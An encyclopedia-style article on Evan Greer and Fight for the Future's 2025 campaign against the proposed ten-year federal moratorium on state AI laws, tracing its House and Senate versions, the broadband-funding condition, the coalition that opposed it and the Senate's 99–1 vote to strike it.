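# Evan Greer and Fight for the Future against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

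## What the moratorium would have done

Evan Greer and Fight for the Future, the American digital-rights group Greer directs, campaigned in 2025 against a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The House of Representatives passed this moratorium as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a note by the privacy group EPIC.

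### A ban inside a budget bill

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Courts sometimes infer preemption because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because Congress meant to occupy a whole field. Here Congress would have written the prohibition into the statute itself, which is called express preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained this distinction for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that backed the idea. The moratorium came with no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Congress could have passed some during the ten years but had no duty to.

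Supporters of the moratorium probably chose a budget bill because it needed fewer votes in the Senate. An ordinary bill often needs 60 of the 100 votes to end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to close debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on spending, revenue and the debt limit, needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule, and the presiding officer then decides on the advice of an official called the parliamentarian. Saving a provision that fails takes 60 votes. The vice president can overrule the parliamentarian, though nobody had done so in 50 years, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

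Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the Byrd Rule's six tests, which exclude provisions with no budgetary effect and provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a policy aim. Supporters could answer that the moratorium belonged to a spending programme, and that a single national market for AI would raise tax revenue. But almost any measure that helps business might eventually raise revenue, so accepting the second argument would mean the Byrd Rule excluded very little.

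### The House versions

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text on 11 May 2025, as section 43201(c) of its part of the bill. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported that no state or "political subdivision" (such as a city or county) could enforce any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The same section set aside money, $500 million by the time the bill passed the House, for commercial AI in the Commerce Department's own computer systems. This gave the ban a weak connection to the budget, since the states received none of the money and could not escape the ban by refusing it. A state that disobeyed would have lost in court, where a company could invoke the federal statute against it, but would not have lost any grants.

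Hung (2026) quotes this wording in the law article *State Autonomy in AI Governance* and describes the section as an attempt to end the states' legal engagement with AI altogether. That goes too far, since even the committee's draft listed exemptions.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with two changes to the moratorium. It now covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce", and it spared any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and mattered for the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged that the commerce wording would probably save a New Hampshire law that forbids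 state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. The wording would rarely have saved laws on private companies' products, because most commercial software crosses state lines.

The remaining exemptions are harder to pin down. The text as the Transparency Coalition, a group opposed to the ban, reprints it protects a law that

- has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or of streamlining permits and similar procedures for it;
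- puts no substantive requirement on AI, such as rules on design, data handling or civil liability, unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a generally applicable law; and
- charges no fee or bond beyond a reasonable, cost-based one that treats AI like comparable systems.

A generally applicable law covers AI and non-AI conduct alike, as a general ban on fraud does. The House added that such a law must treat AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Frazier and Thierer present the three items as separate exemptions, any one of which would be enough, but the list joins them with "and". Read literally, the list required a law to meet all three conditions, and a fraud statute would have failed because it was not passed to promote AI. Courts might well have spared it anyway because a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI. Still, the drafting left doubt about the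 very laws that supporters promised would stay in force.

The range of blocked laws depended heavily on the third category of technology, the automated decision system. Both the House and Senate texts defined it as any process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Credit scores fit that definition, as does a lot of older software. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely block an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. He thought Texas's general privacy act might also be at risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, an analysis by the policy-tracking firm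 MultiState, listed Colorado's 2024 act on AI developers and deployers and bans on using AI to set rents as near-certain to be blocked. It listed rules for self-driving cars, disclaimers on political deepfakes and limits on algorithmic feeds for children as probable.

### The Senate's broadband version

The Senate needed a text that looked more like a budget measure, and on 5 June its Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, published one. Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) gives it in full. The text amended the statute behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives the states $42.45 billion to build high-speed internet. It added $500 million to the programme, allowed spending on AI infrastructure, and put the ten-year moratorium into the same statute. The Commerce Department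 could award no further BEAD money to a state that broke the moratorium, and could take back ("deobligate") money it had already awarded.

The committee kept the description of the blocked laws but removed the exemption for criminal penalties. It also gave generally applicable laws slightly more protection by dropping the House's requirement that they treat comparable systems identically.

Readers disagreed at once about which states the ban covered. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the moratorium was gone and that only a condition on the new $500 million remained. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagreed in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. It argued that the clause containing the prohibition named every "eligible entity", which meant every state, and did not mention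 accepting funds. This is the better reading of the 5 June wording, under which a state could have declined the money and still been unable to enforce its AI laws.

Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee released a new text on 25 June that largely met the objection. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and confined it to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. The parliamentarian had already found on 21 June that the provision satisfied the Byrd Rule, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. But on 26 June Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian now saw a possible violation and had advised a rewrite, according to the same think tank's *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Another draft followed the next day. The committee also announced a second favourable ruling in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders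 Voice Support*, where Cruz declared the issue "settled".

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The dispute over how much money states could lose mattered because it determined whether they had a real choice. MultiState pointed out that a state might give up its share of a $500 million fund to keep its AI laws, but losing its share of $42 billion would be a much bigger sacrifice.

Cruz maintained that only the small fund was at stake. His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, says a state would have to pause its laws "if - and only if" it chose to take some of the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the entire programme was at risk. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* pointed out that the funding freeze applied to money under "this section",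 which was the whole BEAD statute. States would also have to certify their compliance even if they wanted no new money. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million award, had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks, and already had an AI disclosure law.

*The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary by Bullock and Arnold (2025), took a position between those of the two senators, and its reading seems the soundest. Unlike Cantwell, Bullock and Arnold accepted that the freeze itself covered only new money, but they found no such limit on the power to take back awards. A state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million and later broke the pause by mistake could therefore lose all its BEAD funding. A state that refused the new money was safer but still at some risk. If the Commerce Department withdrew its award for another reason, such as poor performance,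 the state could get the money back only by accepting the pause.

The Center for American Progress believed that the 27 June draft had fixed nearly all of this. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the problem remained on the afternoon of 30 June. No court had to settle the question. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the programme, wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", but because the programme was optional, it could do that only if every state joined.

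Bullock and Arnold also thought that private companies could probably have enforced the pause themselves by suing to stop a state from applying its law, because courts had allowed such suits over similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. This made the Byrd Rule problem worse, because the pause had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and a right for companies outside the grant agreement to sue is hard to describe that way.

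### The Blackburn–Cruz revision

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which guards recording artists against AI imitations of their voices and images. On 29 June she and Cruz proposed a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five. The pause still applied only to states that took new BEAD money, and they still risked losing their funding if they broke it. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists the compromise as withdrawn on 1 July.

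The amendment exempted generally applicable laws and listed as examples those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, these laws had to address AI without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on it.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this test undid the promise. The ELVIS Act falls almost wholly on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate nearly by definition. They also thought the placement of a comma suggested that the test applied to every law on the exempt list. A supporter of the pause disagreed in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, predicting that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. That prediction may be fair, but it does not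 answer Arnold and Bullock's point about the wording.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists state laws that Cantwell's side said the moratorium would block. The list is more convincing on laws that make chatbots identify themselves, which apply only to AI and would have had trouble qualifying as general laws. The claim that the moratorium would block old robocall laws, including an Arkansas one from 1981, is unconvincing, because a machine that dials numbers from a list hardly makes predictions or recommendations.

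### Why supporters wanted it

Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that large companies could afford to comply with a "patchwork" of fifty sets of state rules, but small ones could not. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, said that compliance on "a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, added a political reason for acting early. He said at a House hearing that state legislatures grow attached to their own frameworks and had already resisted a federal privacy law on those grounds.

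Estimates of the amount of state AI legislation vary with what is counted. Frazier and Thierer reported that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were introduced across the country in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. The R Street piece on the Blackburn–Cruz deal wrongly calls these "laws", though most bills never pass. Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) cited a National Conference of State Legislatures figure of over 75 measures that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted that year, as of late June. Neither figure shows how many laws the moratorium would have blocked. The smaller one covers AI measures generally, including any that promote the technology, and omits laws from earlier years, such as Colorado's. Cantwell's office instead counted by type and named 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out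 of profiling.

R Street called a pause a "learning period", in which existing law would deal with harms while Congress worked out what else was needed. Frazier and Thierer answered the complaint that this meant preemption with nothing in its place by citing the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. In both, Congress removed state barriers without creating a new regulatory regime, and they credit that restraint with the growth of the American internet. Their examples from banking and medicines help their case less, because federal standards apply there in place of state rules. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, but his comparison has the same weakness, because the European Union has a common AI law and the moratorium offered none.

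Cruz's summary put the most weight on China. It warned that America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" unless Congress acted soon, and said that no single state should set the rules for the whole country. The document gives no evidence that state laws had slowed any American developer, so the argument rests on what they might do later. Even some people who accepted the argument criticized the broadband version. *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*, a statement from the law-and-economics research centre ICLE, agreed that ill-conceived state AI laws "deserve a pause" but said that using broadband money to get one would set a bad precedent for Congress.

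## The case Greer's organisation made, and how well it holds

Evan Greer is a folk-punk musician from Boston and one of the most prominent American campaigners for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Greer was previously campaign director of Fight for the Future, which Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded in 2011. The group specializes in getting large numbers of people to contact officials at short notice. In 2014, Greer helped organize Internet Slowdown Day, when thousands of websites displayed a loading symbol and urged visitors to write to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in support of net neutrality.

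After the FCC moved to repeal its net neutrality rules in December 2017, Fight for the Future turned part of its effort to California, whose legislature passed a strong net neutrality bill in August 2018. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that states could make such rules. The group had therefore already used state law to restore protections removed at the federal level. A federal ban on state AI laws would have prevented it from doing the same for AI.

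Facial recognition gave the group another reason to worry about the moratorium. In 2019 Greer and Tom Morello, the guitarist of Rage Against the Machine, publicized a campaign that got more than 40 large music festivals, including Coachella and Bonnaroo, to say they would not use the technology on their audiences. Those promises were voluntary, so the moratorium would not have affected them. But the group also wanted to stop the police from using facial recognition. Congress had not passed the national ban the group asked for, and the existing legal limits came from states and cities.

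There is no known statement by Greer on the moratorium from May to July 2025, so the campaign's words are the organisation's, not Greer's.

### The late-June campaign

Fight for the Future timed its appeal for the last days before the Senate vote. Its unsigned action page, *Don't let Congress block AI regulations for 10 years!*, had a tool that called visitors, suggested what to say and connected them to a senator's office. The script advised callers to be polite and to ask for an amendment removing the moratorium from the budget bill. A Fight for the Future email signed "Alex" made the same request. It cites an article of 22 June and mentions an expected vote "this weekend", so it probably went out in the week before 28 June.

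The page and the email together made five arguments against the moratorium. It would end existing limits on facial recognition. People would lose protection from biased software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. States that regulated AI anyway would lose broadband money meant for rural and low-income communities. Finally, the moratorium would shut down the debate about how to regulate AI.

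The group also complained that Ted Cruz had rewritten the provision "to sneak it through" a budget bill where it did not belong. Cruz did rewrite it to satisfy the Byrd Rule, but "sneak" is unfair because his committee published its drafts.

### Limits on facial recognition

Alex wrote in an email that the moratorium could erase years of work on laws restricting facial recognition. The email did not mention the House version's narrow exceptions, which include ones for generally applicable laws and for criminal provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), which the email's footnote leads to, describes these exceptions.

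A city ordinance that forbids the police to use facial recognition is a good test of the group's case, because it is the kind of law the group most wanted to keep. The House text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, covered cities as well as states. It also covered facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored images and returns likely matches that the police use to decide whom to question. Such software is an automated decision system under the bill's definition. It is also an "artificial intelligence system", a term the bill applied to any tool that runs even partly on AI.

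An order to a city's own police less clearly regulates AI "entered into interstate commerce". Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, thought rules on AI developed by a state for its own use would survive, but rules on buying and using commercial products would not. Her examples of blocked laws include the New Hampshire act on state agencies, which among other things forbids them to use real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant. Haykel had judged that the commerce wording would probably save the same act. Cantwell's reading fits the words better, because a product sold across state lines has entered interstate commerce whoever uses it. Still, a court might have hesitated to let Congress use such general wording to void a city's instructions to its own employees.

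If the ordinance was covered, the House exemptions would have helped it very little. Its purpose is to stop the use of AI, so it doesn't qualify as a law that removes obstacles to the technology. It is hardly a generally applicable law either, since it singles out one technology. An ordinance that made the police seek approval for every kind of surveillance equipment would have had a better chance. The ban could have survived as a criminal law only if officers who broke it faced criminal penalties.

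However, the bill would not have made police forces buy the software. A city council could still have refused to pay for it, but could no longer have enforced the ban in court if a police department went ahead anyway.

The Senate's 5 June text, as Transparency Coalition reprints it, worsened the ordinance's position by removing the criminal exemption. The 25 June text limited the ban to recipients of new broadband money. As the Center for American Progress quotes it, the ban applied to any state "or political subdivision thereof to which amounts made available under this section are obligated". One could read this as letting a city that received no money itself enforce its ordinance, even if its state had received some.

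The Blackburn–Cruz revision of 29 June added a test of "undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock thought this made it more likely that some facial recognition laws would lose their exemption. Their comment implies that some of these laws, presumably broader ones on biometric data, had been exempt until then, which the campaign's texts did not allow for. The National Women's Law Center Action Fund was more careful, complaining in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that the revision gave "no certainty" that such laws would be safe. The Consumer Federation of America went too far in claiming that the moratorium would prohibit "any controls" on invasive facial recognition.

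Fight for the Future was right to fear that the moratorium threatened outright bans, especially under the House text. It exaggerated when it said the moratorium would wipe out "all the progress".

### Biased decisions and Colorado's AI Act

The group's action page warned that it would be "impossible to enforce" new and existing laws against discrimination. Supporters had a good answer to this for general laws. The R Street Institute piece on the Blackburn–Cruz deal counts civil rights law among the generally applicable laws that the moratorium exempted, along with product recall powers and the common law. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks a general civil rights law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Federal discrimination law would also have stayed in force, and states could have kept enforcing federal law, as Orrick's *What Happened to the Big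 Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) points out.

The moratorium threatened newer laws that require companies to check their software for bias or tell people when software is judging them. These duties matter because rejected applicants often don't know that a program was involved, so they have little evidence to bring a case under general law. Cantwell's summary lists 17 states whose privacy laws require companies to assess the risks of some data processing, including profiling. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block the provisions of those laws that apply to AI systems but leave other parts in force. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, told senators that the moratorium would "undermine" state protections against discriminatory AI, which is more accurate than saying it would make them "impossible to enforce".

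Some supporters described the bill as narrower than it was. The American Innovators Network wrote in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that the pause restricted only laws that try to control the architecture, design or training of AI models, and that transparency requirements would stay enforceable. But the bill covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and it expressly ruled out special requirements on documentation, data handling and civil liability. It would very probably have blocked a law requiring landlords to disclose their use of tenant-scoring software, even though such a law doesn't regulate how models are trained.

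Cruz gave a similar assurance. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as saying that "any law of general applicability is not covered". It also quotes Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who responded that he still saw "too much risk" to his state's ELVIS Act and its privacy law. Skrmetti is a Republican whose office enforces state law, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as campaign rhetoric.

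Colorado's AI Act is an example of this newer kind of law. It requires the developers of high-risk AI systems, and the businesses that deploy them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that follow the steps specified in the act are presumed to have taken such care.

Under the House text, Colorado could not have enforced the act, because it regulates AI by name, its duties do not apply to a human recruiter or loan officer, and they carry no criminal penalty. The 5 June Senate text would have blocked the act for the same reasons and put the state's broadband money at risk. From 25 June, Colorado could have kept the act by turning down the new money. If it had accepted the money, it could still have argued that the act fell under the last revision's exemption for laws on unfair or deceptive practices. But the act's whole burden falls on AI,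 so it would have had difficulty passing the "disproportionate burden" test, as Arnold and Bullock expected of the ELVIS Act.

When the Senate voted, Colorado's act was not due to take effect until 1 February 2026. The House moratorium would have started on the day the bill became law, so Colorado could not have enforced the act before the summer of 2035. Colorado and California were ahead in passing laws but had not yet enforced the main ones, which counts against the group's claim that they were "leading the way in enforcing" protections. Two of the California laws on Cantwell's list, on training data and labelling AI content, were not due to start until January 2026. Alex's footnote for Colorado was about a proposal to extend the state's insurance rules on AI to health and car insurers, and the one for California linked to another of the group's own campaign pages.

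### Nothing in place of state law

The strongest of the five complaints is that Congress was removing state protections "without offering any alternatives". This was true of every draft, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that seldom agrees with Fight for the Future, made the same objection. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Heritage's objection that there were "no federal safeguards to replace them".

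The bill did not require Congress to write national rules during the moratorium, though supporters expected it to. Fight for the Future described Congress as "too broken and slow-moving" to do much. If that is roughly right, companies would have had little reason to press Congress to move faster once state laws no longer constrained them.

### The broadband money

Fight for the Future told its supporters that states which chose to regulate AI would lose broadband funding. That was a fair description of the 5 June text, but by the last weekend of June it was too simple, because a state could refuse the new $500 million and keep its AI laws. Cantwell noted that the new money equalled 1.2% of the existing BEAD budget, but she still thought the whole programme was at risk. In Arnold and Bullock's reading, a state that refused the new money was safer, though not entirely safe.

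The group had better grounds for distrusting the officials who would run the programme. The Center for American Progress noted that no state had yet received its full award, and that the Commerce Department had already revoked its approval of three states' final plans. A department with that much control could have pressed states to join regardless of what the statute meant. The group wrote that states would lose their funding, when the defensible claim was that they could.

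The action page also combined consequences from different versions of the bill, warning that AI laws would be impossible to enforce and that states that regulated anyway would lose money. The House version included only the first consequence. Only the 5 June draft exposed every state to both, and the committee had replaced it before the weekend of the expected vote.

### An end to debate

Alex wrote that a ten-year ban on enforcement "completely shuts down all discussion". Taken literally, this is wrong, because states could have kept passing AI laws and Congress could have acted at any time. The Joint Center, a think tank, made a related mistake. It wrote that states would have to certify that they had not passed laws restricting AI, but the Senate text dealt only with enforcement.

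Cantwell's summary makes the point better. States could still have legislated, but they would probably not have bothered with laws they could not enforce. They would also have stopped learning from the laws they had, so R Street's "learning period" would have produced very little evidence about whether a law like Colorado's reduces discrimination or merely adds paperwork.

Colorado's later experience suggests how such a debate might continue. By May 2026 the start of the state's AI Act had moved to 30 June and a bill to amend the act was pending, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* covers a court fight over the state's law that was under way by October. If the moratorium had blocked the law until 2035, legislators and companies would have had much less reason to argue over it.

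### "All state and local regulation"

The action page opened by describing the moratorium as "blocking all state and local regulation of AI technology for 10 years". That description omits the exemptions for laws that promote AI, for generally applicable laws and, in the House bill, for provisions with criminal penalties. Cantwell, who also firmly opposed the moratorium, acknowledged that criminal laws against sexually explicit deepfakes would survive the House version, although victims would lose the right to sue under state laws written for AI images.

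The action page mentioned none of these exemptions. The group could have accurately said that the House bill applied to "most state and local laws written specifically for AI", which would still have been alarming. For the text before the Senate that weekend, it would have had to add "in any state that takes the new broadband money".

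## How the coalition formed and the Senate voted 99–1

Fight for the Future was one of more than 140 organisations that signed the main joint letter against the moratorium. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent the letter to House leaders on 19 May 2025, five days after the committee approved the first text. The signers included unions of teachers, nurses and musicians, as well as climate groups, school superintendents, the software maker Mozilla and a group of Amazon employees. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the signers admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill.

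They agreed that companies should answer for the harm their AI does. Their examples were chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, biased medical software and deepfake pornography. They mentioned policing once and never mentioned facial recognition, which was prominent in Fight for the Future's own appeal. They also exaggerated as the group did, calling the moratorium a "total immunity provision" despite its exemptions. But they had a better answer to the point that general laws would survive. They argued that without disclosure rules, regulators would struggle to enforce even those laws.

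Demand Progress sent a second letter to the Senate on 25 June, and Fight for the Future signed again. It called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and said that "no version" of the moratorium would be acceptable, so the signers had already ruled out the compromise that was offered four days later.

### State officials

Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* put the number of legislators at more than 260, a small share of the roughly 7,400 nationwide. The moratorium threatened work that many state legislators had already done. Stanford researchers cited by The Markup, a technology news site, counted 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016.

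The attorneys general enforce state consumer law, so they stood to lose the ability to bring some cases. Demand Progress named seven who, it said, had shown interest in AI enforcement that the moratorium would bar, but this was partly wrong. Its source for Massachusetts is guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI, much of which would have survived as general law. Its source for Alabama is a request that Congress ban a Chinese AI platform from government devices, which has nothing to do with enforcing state law.

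The governors objected to losing power to Washington. They wrote that states should remain "laboratories of democracy", and Venzke (2025) quoted the passage to senators on behalf of the ACLU. Their letter probably influenced Republicans more than anything from Fight for the Future could. Sixteen of the 17 signers' states had two Republican senators each, which made up 32 of the 53 Republicans in the Senate. The governor of Texas, Cruz's state, did not sign.

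### Children, workers and AI safety

Child-safety groups formed a second coalition. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, announced a letter from 77 organisations. By 30 June, a similar letter had more than 130 signers, including Demand Progress but not Fight for the Future. These groups wanted states to stay free to regulate chatbots and social media feeds for minors. Fight for the Future, by contrast, had campaigned since 2022 against the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the best-known federal bill on how online platforms treat minors.

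Unions worried about automation and employers' use of AI. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents over 40,000 workers, told senators that AI was disrupting jobs in ports, warehouses and hospitals. Civil-rights groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights came closest to Fight for the Future's argument about biased decisions. The ACLU shared that concern and announced that it would count the vote in its ratings of senators.

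AI-safety groups, which work on the dangers of advanced AI, joined both coalitions. Encode helped lead the child-safety letters, and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the Demand Progress letters and the 30 June letter. But only part of one sentence in the Demand Progress letters covered the large-scale dangers that concern much of this field, such as AI that helps make biological weapons. The safety groups evidently found it easier to win allies on children's safety.

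The industry was divided as well. Insurance Journal reported that Google and OpenAI had expressed support for Congress taking AI regulation away from the states. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), Cantwell's list of opponents, includes an op-ed by Anthropic, a competitor of both. It also lists the National Association of Evangelicals, the country's insurance commissioners and an interview with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The list shows how broad the opposition was, but it is weak evidence of how hard anyone on it worked.

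### The Republican opponents

Democrats were united against the moratorium but held only 47 seats, so they needed Republicans. Blackburn was the most important. She was mainly concerned about children and recording artists, who are a large constituency in Tennessee. On 18 June she appeared with Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states to oppose the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported.

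News From The States expected three more Republican senators to vote against the moratorium: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected on states' rights grounds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) attributed the wider Republican resistance to some senators valuing their states' existing AI laws and others disliking the risk to popular internet grants.

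Fight for the Future had made the point about broadband too. But it wanted state laws because they restrained surveillance and discrimination, while a states' rights conservative could defend a state's power to pass AI laws without liking any particular one. Paul could also oppose the moratorium without wanting more regulation from anyone.

### From the deal to the vote

By 27 June, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described a "rare alliance" forming between Democrats and hardline Republicans. Cruz then announced that the parliamentarian had ruled in the moratorium's favour for a second time, so the alliance could no longer count on the Byrd Rule and would have to win a vote on the Senate floor.

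On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz for a five-year pause, which put that vote in doubt. If its exemptions for child safety and artists satisfied Blackburn, other Republicans might accept them too. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported on Monday afternoon that Republicans appeared closer to keeping the pause. A vote-a-rama is the long run of amendment votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill.

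The groups the exemptions were supposed to satisfy rejected them within a day. In a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new language without its input. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the deal's "disproportionate burden" test would leave even Tennessee's ELVIS Act exposed. The Writers Guild of America East gave out the Senate's telephone number and told people to call at once.

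The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought the deal was in one way worse than the text it replaced. In *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*, Calemine pointed out that the burden test now applied to common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases. People harmed by AI often rely on common law when they sue for negligence or invasion of privacy. This was a fair reading, because the deal listed common law among the exempt laws and appeared to attach the test to it.

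Late on Monday, Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a framework for online privacy. News From The States took her to mean that the deal protected children less well than KOSA would. But she also made KOSA a condition for preemption, so she was not rejecting preemption altogether.

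Cruz withdrew the compromise and spoke on the Senate floor at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. He urged colleagues to remove the whole provision and blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of a deal he said could have "passed easily". Brown and O'Brien report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he named China and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among the moratorium's opponents, although 17 Republican governors had also asked for its removal. Voting began five minutes after he spoke, and Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records the result at 4:24 a.m.

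### Which amendment passed

News reports disagree about who sponsored the successful amendment, partly because senators filed two with the same purpose. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed the first on 30 June, and the ACLU and AFL-CIO letters asked senators to support that one. Cantwell then proposed the same amendment with Blackburn, as she recounts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Senate voted on the second version. A Republican lead sponsor presumably made it easier for other Republicans to support the amendment.

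| Amendment | Sponsor | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2602 | Cruz, on Blackburn's behalf | Cut the pause to five years and add exemptions | Withdrawn |
| No. 2763 | Cantwell and Markey | Remove the provision | No vote |
| No. 2814 | Blackburn, with Cantwell | Remove the provision | Adopted, 99–1 |

The draft by Blackburn and Cantwell names only the two of them, and its operative text is "Strike section 40012." Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) and Inside Privacy also name Markey and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine. EPIC listed Collins as a sponsor but not Markey, whom it thanked two paragraphs later. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim were added later as cosponsors. Collins and Markey are not among these additions, so they had probably signed on before Blackburn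 formally submitted the amendment. In all, the sponsors were three Republicans and four Democrats.

Because the Senate had not adjourned since Monday 30 June, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the vote, No. 363, under that date rather than the day it took place.

### What 99–1 measures

Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. MeriTalk wrongly reported his vote as the single "yes". Tillis had announced that weekend that he would not seek re-election, and said this gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". He opposed the entire budget bill a few hours later, so he was not voting out of party loyalty.

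Cruz voted with 98 other senators to remove the moratorium, so they can hardly all have disliked it. StateScoop wrote that the ban had "lost virtually all support before a vote", which is true of support for keeping it in this bill. Once Blackburn had left the deal and Cruz had given up, voting to keep the provision would have achieved nothing and would have offended governors, parents' groups and unions. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to The Hill, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

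The Senate never held a recorded vote on the moratorium while it could still have passed, and such a vote would have been much closer than 99–1. Blackburn's amendment was the only one of the session that passed on a recorded vote with Democratic support, and most of the others failed roughly along party lines. Republican interest in preemption continued after the vote. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee that wrote the first version, said afterwards, "We're still gonna work it."

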